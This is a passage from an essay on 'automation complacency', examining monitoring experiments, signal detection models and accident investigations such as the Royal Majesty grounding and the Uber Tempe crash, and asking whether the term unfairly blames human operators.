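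While the aid was right, students who would later accept its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as those who would reject it. When the aid was wrong, only the students who rejected its diagnosis slowed down. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who accepted it had probably looked at the readings without noticing that they contradicted the diagnosis. If these students had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, we would expect them to have slowed down too.

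However, students may have slowed down because they had already noticed something odd, so the extra time does not show that reading more slowly would have prevented the others' errors. No one recorded eye movements either, so some students may have clicked readings open out of habit without looking at them. If so, the clicks overstate how much the students sampled, and some of these errors were ordinary failures to look.

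A second experiment involved the same 88 students whose checking Reichenbach and colleagues had described in 2010. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong. The student then had to report the diagnosis, the readings they had opened and how those readings were related.

Eleven students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed. Only one knew the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted its diagnosis anyway.

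Three of the four who misreported the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. They may have seen what they expected to see, or they may have read the value correctly, forgotten it within seconds and filled the gap from the diagnosis they had just accepted.

By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the necessary readings. But the students who rejected it had a better reason to remember the contradictory reading, since it was presumably why they did so. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. The finding that full checking often fails to prevent the error is therefore fairly secure, but the explanation that students looked without seeing depends on reading times and the reports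 of four people.

### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a fault from a normal reading, from the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before responding. Faults usually look more abnormal than normal readings, but the two overlap, because a wandering pointer can look slightly off when nothing is wrong. The person responds when a reading looks abnormal enough to exceed the criterion. Someone with a stricter criterion raises fewer false alarms but misses more faults.

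With an eye tracker and a count of false alarms, a researcher can in principle distinguish three causes of a miss.

| Cause of the miss | Eye movements | Detection and false alarms | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not looking | No look during the fault | Faults are missed mainly when nobody looks | More looks, or better-timed ones |
| Looking without taking in | A look during the fault | Low sensitivity | A clearer display, fewer competing tasks |
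| Requiring too much evidence | A look during the fault | Normal sensitivity, few false alarms | Training or rewards for responding sooner |

In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) divide the possibilities more finely. A person may see something and forget it, see it but lack the confidence to report it, or perhaps see it without noticing it. Or the person's vision may be degraded, work only unconsciously, or fail altogether.

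Nartker and colleagues studied inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with one thing fail to report another in plain view. People who said they had seen nothing unusual still did better than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was red or blue, so they had taken in more than they reported. Nartker and colleagues think people fail to report the object because inattention weakens the impression and because they then want stronger evidence before saying they saw anything.

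Researchers could use the same method with automation. When the volunteer misses a fault, the experimenter could stop the simulation and ask her which of the four gauges was out of range. If she had taken in nothing, she would guess correctly 25% of the time. A much better score would suggest that information was reaching her without leading her to press the key.

### A strict criterion can be the right one

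An ideal observer needs stronger evidence of a fault when faults are rare. She responds only when her impression is more than *R* times as likely to come from a fault as from a normal reading, where

*R* = (odds against a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

In the MATB, two ten-second faults in ten minutes are visible for 20 of the 600 seconds, so about one look in 30 falls on a fault and the odds against a fault are 29 to 1. The table shows how often an ideal observer would miss a fault she is looking at, if she judged each look by itself. It assumes a sensitivity of 3, meaning that the average fault reading and the average normal reading are three standard deviations apart. She would miss only 7% of the faults she looked at if faults were as common as normal readings and misses were as bad as false alarms.

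| Faults left by the automation | Missed despite a look, if both errors are equally bad | Missed despite a look, if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Seven in ten minutes | 20% | 6% |
| Two in ten minutes | 35% | 13% |
| One in half an hour | 59% | 30% |

These misses add to those that happen between looks. They extend Moray's defence of operators, because an operator who looks at the best rate and correctly weighs what she sees will miss more failures than a model that accounts only for looking predicts.

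The defence is weaker for the MATB than the table suggests, because pressing the key when nothing is wrong does little harm there and an ideal observer would respond on slight evidence. The defence is stronger when a false alarm has serious consequences, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine.

An operator who is unsure can also look again, but whether this helps depends on the type of error. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish stochastic errors, which happen at random, from deterministic ones, which happen every time a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. For an operator who misses 35% of the faults she looks at, a second look reduces the share missed to about 12% if her errors are random, but leaves it at 35% if she fails to recognise the same faults every time.

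Poor recognition also changes how often an operator should look. In the earlier model, where looks are random and a miss is as bad as 100 looks, an operator who recognises every fault should look every 8.3 seconds when there are two faults in ten minutes. If she recognises only a random half of the faults she looks at, each look is less useful, so she should look slightly less often, every 9.8 seconds. She will then miss 60% of the faults instead of 30%. With seven faults in ten minutes, poor recognition means she should look more often, every 2.8 seconds instead of every 4.1. A researcher who assumes perfect recognition can therefore set the optimal rate too high or too low.

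### Long watches

Mackworth and others found that people detect fewer signals as a long watch goes on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, does not by itself show that people are taking in less information.

Suppose an operator responds to 80% of faults and 10% of normal readings in her first ten minutes. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d*′, is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a distance along the normal curve. Her *d*′ is 2.1. Later she responds to only 60% of faults. If her false-alarm rate has also dropped, to 3%, her *d*′ is still 2.1, so she can tell faults from normal readings as well as before but has become stricter about what she calls a fault. If her false-alarm rate is still 10%, her *d*′ has fallen to 1.5, and she is taking in less information.

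An operator who starts to require more evidence before reporting a fault may be acting sensibly if she began by expecting more faults than there were. Becoming less able to tell faults from normal operation is harder to justify, unless staying alert takes a lot of effort. Neither change is complacency in Moray's strict sense if she still looks at least as often as before.

The decline that Molloy and Parasuraman found with a single failure could be of either kind, because one hit or miss is not enough to calculate a person's sensitivity.

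### Rare targets in visual search

People also miss more targets in a visual search when the targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and that drivers are less likely to notice a road hazard when hazards are rare.

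*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that the signals in most vigilance tasks soon disappear, while a radiologist searches an image that stays in view until the radiologist moves on. A tumour cannot appear and disappear between looks, so Moray's explanation for missing brief failures does not apply.

A higher miss rate can still be reasonable when targets are rare. An observer with the sensitivity assumed above would miss 7% of targets at 50% prevalence. At 1% prevalence, if a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, she should require enough evidence before reporting a target that she misses 51%. The people in Wolfe's experiment missed only 30%, so by this standard they adjusted too little. The comparison is rough because a person searching a display also has to decide when to stop. It would also be wrong to weigh the two errors equally in cancer screening,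 where a missed tumour is far worse than a second examination.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) attributes most of the errors to incomplete searches, in which people stop before inspecting the target. This is closer to under-sampling than to looking without seeing. But for searches of moving displays, which are more like the MATB, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes the misses to how much evidence searchers need before they pick out an item. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets on 10% and 50% of trials among 60 people, and attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

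Experts also miss targets both in areas they have searched and in areas they haven't. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) cites estimates that 24% to 36% of the targets missed in mammograms were in areas the radiologist had not searched. By those estimates, the other 64% to 76% were in areas the radiologist had searched.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that only one improved detection. It gave searchers bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right. This resembles the remedy that worked with automation, where operators monitored better after handling the gauges by hand for a while. But the bursts also increased false alarms, so they probably made people readier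 to respond and not just better at seeing. The same may be true of the operators.

*Near-Perfect Automation* (Sibley, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) is probably the closest comparison for supervisors of automation. In the study, 73 people monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Just 34% of people caught the miss, and 67% caught the false alarm.

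People who caught the errors looked at the central feed for longer at a time and returned to it more often, so where people look still matters. But they may again have looked longer partly because they had noticed something wrong. People who missed the errors came to trust the automation more, as one would expect if they thought it had worked perfectly.

### When attention itself has a cost

In most models of optimal looking, the operator incurs a penalty for moving her eyes or neglecting another task, and she always takes in what she looks at. In a newer kind of model, she also incurs a penalty for concentrating, so the best strategy can include lapses of attention.

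In *Attention when you need*, Boominathan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model to explain how mice behaved in a listening task. A mouse heard a random cloud of tones, which changed after an unpredictable delay into three seconds of tones with a regular sweep in pitch. The mouse earned sugar water if it licked during the sweep, and had to wait 14 seconds if it licked too early. The reward alternated between small and large across blocks of trials.

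Every 120 milliseconds, the simulated mouse chooses whether to lick and whether to use high or low attention. High attention gives it more reliable information about the sound but carries a penalty each time. It keeps updating the probability that the sweep has begun based on what it has heard. A learning algorithm finds the strategy that earns the most reward after subtracting the penalties for attention and for early licks.

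The best strategy alternates between high and low attention. If low attention provides no information, the periods of high attention recur regularly. When the reward is larger, the simulated mouse attends more, detects more sweeps and licks too early more often. Real mice changed in the same directions, although the researchers inferred their attention from the model rather than observing it.

The same reasoning applies to an operator who can either glance at a gauge or read it carefully. Suppose a glance catches 50% of the faults she looks at and a careful reading catches 90%. With two faults in ten minutes, one look in 30 falls on a fault, so reading carefully catches one extra fault in every 75 looks. If we ignore the chance of catching the same fault on another look, careful reading is worth the extra effort only if a miss is more than 75 times as bad as that effort. This threshold is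 21 with seven faults in ten minutes and 450 with one in half an hour. An operator for whom a miss is 50 times as bad as the effort should therefore read carefully when the automation is poor and glance when it is good, even though glancing misses half the faults she looks at.

Moray's side could use this to defend misses that follow a look, but the defence is too easy. A researcher who chooses the model's penalty for concentrating after a look can excuse almost any lapse, as can one who chooses the penalty for looking. The models show that an operator who lapses may be monitoring optimally, but they give no reason to presume that she is.

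They also assume that operators control their attention. If misses come from mind wandering, as Dewis and colleagues argue, the operator may have tried to concentrate and failed, rather than chosen to save effort. Such a failure would be neither complacency nor an optimal policy.

The students who opened every reading are hard for the defence to explain. Clicking through evidence without reading it wastes effort, so a student trying to save attention would have done better to skip the clicks. They may have clicked because the experimenters had told them to check, or because the routine had become easy through familiarity. Either reason would make their behaviour understandable, but it would still be a poor way to check a diagnosis.

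The models can still be useful because they predict when lapses should occur. The simulated mouse pays more attention as evidence for a sweep builds up. An operator who saves attention sensibly should therefore lapse soon after a clear sign that all is well, and concentrate once something looks wrong. In Manzey's experiment, 18 correct diagnoses in a row gave students some reason to relax. But those who accepted the wrong diagnosis did not slow down even when the readings they had opened contradicted it.

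## Is "complacency" another way of blaming the operator?

An operator who misses a failure may have checked too rarely, checked as often as was sensible and been unlucky, or looked straight at the failure without noticing it. An investigator who writes "complacency" in an accident report hasn't specified which of these happened. Moray and Inagaki objected on moral grounds that the word blames the operator for what may be a fault in the design.

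The charge is that investigators call an operator complacent only once they know that the operator missed something. The word describes a personal failing, such as self-satisfaction, but the investigators have not worked out how often the operator should have looked, so it adds little to "human error". Once they have found a failing in a person, they also have less reason to ask why the failure was so easy to miss.

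That last step concerns how investigators behave, and it could be false even if the other steps are true. Investigators might wrongly call an operator complacent and still get the display fixed.

### Is complacency a folk model?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel developed the charge into a criticism of their own field. They used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes for a scientific one. They argued that such models replace one broad label with another instead of breaking the first into parts researchers can measure, that no evidence can refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Dekker had made a similar criticism with David Woods in 2002.

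If an investigator believes that complacency caused an accident, nothing the crew did would count against that explanation. The investigator could say the crew were complacent about procedures if they skipped a checklist, or complacent about reading instruments if they completed the checklist but misread one.

The Nautical Institute's *Complacency at work* (2013) explains that investigators used to blame accidents on causes such as unsafe speed in poor visibility, poor maintenance or the lack of a dedicated lookout, and that deeper analysis finds complacency at the root of many of them. But a shipping company knows how to post a lookout or service a pump, and it is much less clear what it should do about complacency. The institute says it doesn't mean the word as an insult, because complacency is a natural response to a familiar situation. If so, crews on thousands of ships that arrive safely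 must also be complacent, and complacency alone cannot explain an accident.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to both papers in 2008, defending three concepts that the critics had attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish it from how well the person performs, so evidence can refute claims about it.

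Complacency was not one of the three, although it had been Dekker and Hollnagel's main example. Parasuraman and Manzey defended the concept two years later in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, describing it as a shift of attention that occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one. On this account, experimenters can vary its causes, such as the number of tasks, and measure its effects. It is also an ordinary lapse under competing demands rather than a vice.

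This answers the complaint about refutation well, at least for laboratory work. When Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker, the group with steady, reliable automation could have looked at the gauges as often as everyone else, but it looked less often. Dekker and Hollnagel had urged researchers to study what people do instead of inferring states of mind, and Moray's strict definition contains no state of mind. The two sides were therefore closer than their tone suggests (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens complained that the critics had caricatured their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra").

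The reply is much weaker when applied to accident reports. An investigator usually has one miss to explain, with no eye-tracking data and no comparison group. Laboratory evidence that busy people look less at reliable automation makes it plausible that a particular officer did so, but it doesn't show that he did, or that he looked less than he should have.

In 2014, Joost de Winter suggested that researchers could avoid the dispute by treating their concepts as purely operational, so that a concept means whatever its measure records and need not correspond to anything in the mind. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, called this an ethical cop-out, because investigators and courts treat the concepts as real. He described a prosecutor who argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.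 He also criticised US investigators for combining complacency with lost situation awareness to explain why an airline crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The crash killed 49 people.

Dekker, following John Flach, objects that such explanations are circular: the crew lost awareness because they were complacent, and we know they were complacent because they lost awareness. He adds that after an accident anyone can find something the operator should have known, because by then we know which facts mattered.

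It is harder to tell how much harm the words themselves do. The court cases Dekker cites concern situation awareness, and a prosecutor without that phrase could have said "careless" instead. Dekker also overstates Moray and Inagaki's argument when he writes that they showed complacency to be nonsense. They argued that missed failures do not prove complacency, and Moray later defined it more strictly than anyone else had.

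*Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker, proposes that systems lose situation awareness, not people. This idea describes one well-documented accident better than "complacency" does.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The officers thought the ship was in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles from its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

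The autopilot steered along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, its speed and its compass heading. Dead reckoning takes no account of wind or current. The receiver gave a series of chirps for one second, then displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It could also have triggered an external alarm, but nobody had connected one. The autopilot kept steering by the estimates, so the ship drifted off its track while the displays showed it on course.

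A second receiver, the Loran-C, calculated the ship's position from radio stations on land. When the master checked it just after the grounding, it showed the correct position, so the information had been available on the bridge without any of the officers knowing it.

| When | What the officers could have noticed | What following it up would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| While the GPS receiver was in dead reckoning | "SOL" and "DR" on its screen | A glance at a small display |
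| As the GPS error grew | A growing gap between the GPS and Loran-C positions | Comparing two readings |
| About 7.20 pm | A radar target they took for the first buoy of the shipping lanes, which nobody had identified by eye | Checking the position another way |
| About 8.30 pm and soon after | A yellow light and then several high red lights to port, which lookouts reported | Checking the chart, or setting the radar to a longer range |
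| By 9.45 pm | No sign of the second buoy | Comparing two readings |
| Shortly after 10.10 pm | Blue and white water dead ahead, which a lookout reported | Slowing down or turning |

The red lights were probably on radio towers at the eastern end of Nantucket, which ships in the lanes can't usually see. The second officer had set his radar to a six-mile range. Minutes before the grounding, the master switched on the other radar, set to a twelve-mile range, and saw the island at once.

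The crew seems to have kept checking. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, and in the last six hours the master telephoned or visited the bridge six times to ask about the buoys or check the ship's progress. But the hourly positions and the ship's position on the radar map the master looked at all came from the GPS receiver. If the officers had checked those positions twice as often, they would still have seen a ship on course. To find the error, they had to notice the letters on the receiver's screen or consult an independent source, so a researcher would have needed to count those checks separately.

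*On Your Watch* (Lützhöft and Dekker, 2002) reconstructs the grounding from the crew's point of view, and the evidence was less one-sided for them than it looks in the table. The first radar target appeared at the time, bearing and distance at which the chief officer expected the buoy, and glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy itself. As far as he could tell, the radar had confirmed the GPS. *On Your Watch* also argues that automation delays both the consequences of an error and the chances to detect it. In the open ocean, for example, an error of a few miles has no visible effect.

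Suppose the second officer began his watch thinking there was one chance in 1,000 that the GPS position was badly wrong. Suppose also that on a correct course he would see puzzling lights on one evening in twenty and fail to find a buoy one time in twenty, while off course he would be certain to do both. The chance that the ship was off course would be about 2% after the lights, and about 29% after the missing buoy as well. In hindsight, people tend to merge the question of whether the ship was probably on course with the question of whether to check. If these invented numbers were right, the officer could reasonably have gone on thinking that the ship was probably on course, but it would have been unreasonable to decide that checking wasn't worth a minute.

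He also told the master that he had seen the second buoy when he had not. He later explained that the GPS showed the ship on track and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. The master gave the reported sightings as one reason for not verifying the position himself. An investigator who classified the false report as complacency would hide one of the most important events of the evening, because making a false report is different from monitoring too little or missing something through bad luck.

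### Could anyone have stated the right amount of checking?

Nobody could have calculated exactly how often the officers should have compared the two receivers, though a rough bound may be enough. An exact figure would require knowing how often GPS receivers lose the satellites unnoticed and how often a grounding follows.

If a comparison takes a minute and a minute of an officer's attention is worth a dollar, comparing the receivers every hour of the 41-hour voyage would cost $41. That would be worth doing if it prevented one such grounding, with its $7 million loss, in about 170,000 voyages. Comparing them once in each four-hour watch would cost about $10 and would only need to prevent one in 700,000. Because the error lasted for hours and kept growing, even one comparison per watch should have caught it.

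The second officer testified that he did not use the Loran-C to verify the GPS, so his checking rate was zero. It is hard to think of a realistic balance of effort and risk that would make zero optimal, so he was complacent in Moray's strict sense on that one check.

One objection is that this calculation picks out the check that would have helped. The officers could have made any number of others, and they would not have had time for a hundred one-minute checks every hour. To guard against hindsight, an investigator should ask whether a check would have been on a short list before the accident. This one would have been, since officers regarded the Loran-C as the backup for the GPS, and both of the day's earlier watch officers said they had checked it.

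The testimony may also be inaccurate. The chief officer testified that the GPS and Loran-C positions were about a mile apart at 6 pm. By 10.25 pm, the GPS position was wrong by at least 15 miles. If both are true, the error grew by more than three miles an hour that evening, although it grew by less than half a mile an hour on average after the navigator's comparison the previous day. The chief officer may have misread the Loran-C, misremembered the comparison or not made it. Even with sworn testimony, investigators had no reliable record of how often anyone compared the two receivers.

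All three watch officers also said they had not seen "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS display, although they knew what the letters meant. If one officer in ten were careless enough to overlook them for a whole watch, and each officer's carelessness were independent of the others', all three would overlook them only one time in 1,000. A display that is hard to notice, or a company that never taught its officers to check it, is a better explanation because it would affect all three. The officers may have picked up the habit from one another, but that too would be a problem with how the ship was run.

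In its statement of the probable cause, the NTSB cited the officers' "overreliance" on the automated features and did not use the word "complacency". It also cited the cruise line's failure to train the officers, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the procedures for using it, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. Like "complacency", "overreliance" leaves open how much reliance would have been right. But the NTSB also sent recommendations to nine organisations, including the makers of the autopilot and the GPS receiver and two bodies that write technical standards. In this case, at least, finding fault with the operators did not distract the investigators from the design.

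### When the company is responsible for complacency

The NTSB used the word "complacency" after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone.

In 2019 the agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But it used the term "automation complacency" to criticise Uber, which had no adequate way to deal with complacency among its operators. Investigators treated complacency much as they might treat fatigue, as a predictable effect of the job that an employer has to plan for. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

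The evidence against this operator was also better than any against the officers of the *Royal Majesty*, because a camera inside the car had recorded where she was looking. Nobody calculated an optimal rate for checking the road, but a car at 40 miles an hour travels about 18 metres every second, so a driver has to look at the road almost continuously. Unlike tracking in the MATB, looking at a phone is not a competing part of the job, so Moray's argument is a weak defence of her.

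Prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Evidently, investigators can use the word "complacency" carefully and still not control who is blamed afterwards. But the prosecutors had the recording and did not need the word. This is some evidence against Dekker's view that such concepts put practitioners in danger.

In other accidents, the operators could hardly have monitored more. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots did not know existed pushed the nose down. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training.

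Hollnagel and Dekker complain more broadly that their field treats variation in how people work as a liability, even though systems function only because people adapt. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new patient monitor before each operation to make it usable. Similarly, an officer who skips a check that rarely reveals a problem saves time on every voyage, and people call the habit complacency only after the officer misses something.

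### From complacency to risk perception

Gemma Innes-Jones proposed that investigators replace the concept of complacency with two narrower ones, risk perception (how dangerous a person thinks a situation is) and risk tolerance (how much danger the person will accept to get something done). A worker who does not know that trains are still running needs different help from one who knows and crosses the tracks anyway to save ten minutes.

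Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) considered this approach in a report on people who work on the track while trains are running. According to Aerossurance, RAIB had counted 71 incidents in 2015 in which moving trains put these workers at risk. When investigators classified accidents and incidents going back to 2005, the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity", which they found in 75% of them. Because this factor is so common, it does little to distinguish one incident from another. RAIB also examined ten recent near misses in detail and judged that a more appropriate perception of the risks might have prevented five.

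In May 2015, a team had a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster. They had walked back along an open line before lunch without trouble, and assumed that they could do the same afterwards. They agreed that complacency had played a part, but risk perception describes the mistake more exactly. If the chance of a dangerous encounter with a train is one in 1,000 per walk, a team will get back safely 99.9% of the time, and if it is one in ten, they will still do so 90% of the time. One safe walk is therefore very weak evidence of which risk they face, but the team treated it as good evidence.

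Innes-Jones cites research in which managers who had experienced a near miss later rated the risk lower and made riskier decisions. They seem to have counted the near miss as a success. An operator who never learns about the failures she missed makes a similar error.

The new vocabulary still places the problem in the worker's head. RAIB recommended that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, review how it develops leadership and risk perception in its staff. Yet RAIB also found that in more than half of the incidents, site conditions had changed from those the planners had assumed, which points at least as much to the planning. RAIB's *Human performance in signalling operations* (2020) states that its investigations do not aim to establish blame or liability. That rule is useful for investigators, but a worker whose "risk perception" is said to need improvement may feel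 almost as blamed as one called complacent.

Innes-Jones also suggests disguising safety measures where possible, because people who know they are protected take more risks. This would be a bad idea for automation. An operator can check the automation at the right rate only if she knows how often it fails, and if she doesn't know how well it protects her, she will waste attention on it.

For some accidents, investigators don't need to label the person's state of mind. In 1999 a commuter train passed a red signal near Ladbroke Grove in London and went into the path of an express. *Quantitative modelling in cognitive ergonomics* combines the train's "black box" data and the public inquiry's findings with a mathematical model to estimate the probability that the driver observed and identified the signal. If an ordinary driver on that approach would often have failed to observe and identify it,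 the remedy is to move or redesign the signal, whatever this driver's attitude was.

### Does telling people to be vigilant work?

If complacency is a failing of character, the natural remedy is to urge people to try harder, and that may help somewhat. Thackray and Touchstone partly credited their instructions for their radar students' good performance, though those students also had fewer competing tasks than people in the MATB. But in the Berlin experiments, some students followed a wrong diagnosis even though the experimenters had told them to check every one.

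Innes-Jones notes that information alone does not change behaviour, and that warnings work better when they give the probability and severity of a risk and describe how to reduce it. "Compare the GPS with the Loran-C every hour, because the GPS receiver can lose the satellites without sounding an alarm" would therefore be a better instruction than "stay vigilant". It also specifies which source the officer should check, which mattered more on the *Royal Majesty* than how hard he tried. However, following even a good instruction takes attention from other tasks, and the people who write instructions rarely say which ones.

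A well-designed alarm can remove the need for most of an operator's checks. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot received positions from both receivers at once, but its designers had built it to use only one. A program could have compared the two positions continuously. The receivers normally differed by up to a mile, so the designers might have set an alarm to sound at three miles. If the GPS error grew steadily after the navigator's first comparison, that alarm would have sounded more than a day before the grounding.

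The threshold matters because a more sensitive alarm can sound falsely more often. If it did so on one voyage in ten, while the GPS failed unnoticed on one in 1,000, about 99% of its alarms would be false, and an officer who ignored them would nearly always be right. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal* quotes a warning against treating any new alarm as a solution. The evidence for alarms is also mixed, since people who controlled a simulated drone did worse with an unreliable alarm than with none. Bainbridge's problem remains too, because somebody has to notice when the alarm itself fails.

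Moving the gauges in the MATB did not solve the problem, but it also did not make a failure look any different from normal operation. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* needed a display that showed this difference. Their radar map would have been much more useful if the ship's symbol had changed colour when the GPS receiver began to estimate its position. This kind of change has indirect support from Bailey's finding that people monitored hard-to-check displays worst.

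The best evidence is for reducing workload, since participants in the 1993 study who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure. In practice, this usually means employing someone else to do either the other tasks or the watching, and the watcher may then get bored. A second person also doesn't help if nobody acts on what they see. The *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts reported the lights and the discoloured water, but the second officer acknowledged each report and did nothing.

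Designers can also hand the task back to the operator from time to time, which improved monitoring in the MATB. Professional Mariner quotes the engineer Martyn Thomas making the same case for real equipment. He argues that people are the backup for the automation and get no practice if nobody ever switches it off.

If the officers had navigated by Loran-C for one hour of each watch, their plotted position would have jumped by several miles when they changed over, and they would have discovered the failure without having to suspect it. The MATB experiments did not test this additional benefit. But people working by hand make mistakes that the automation would not. An airline that had its pilots hand-fly more approaches would have to weigh those extra errors against the failures that practised pilots would catch. A laboratory experiment in which the automation fails every few minutes can't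 supply those numbers for a system that fails once a year.
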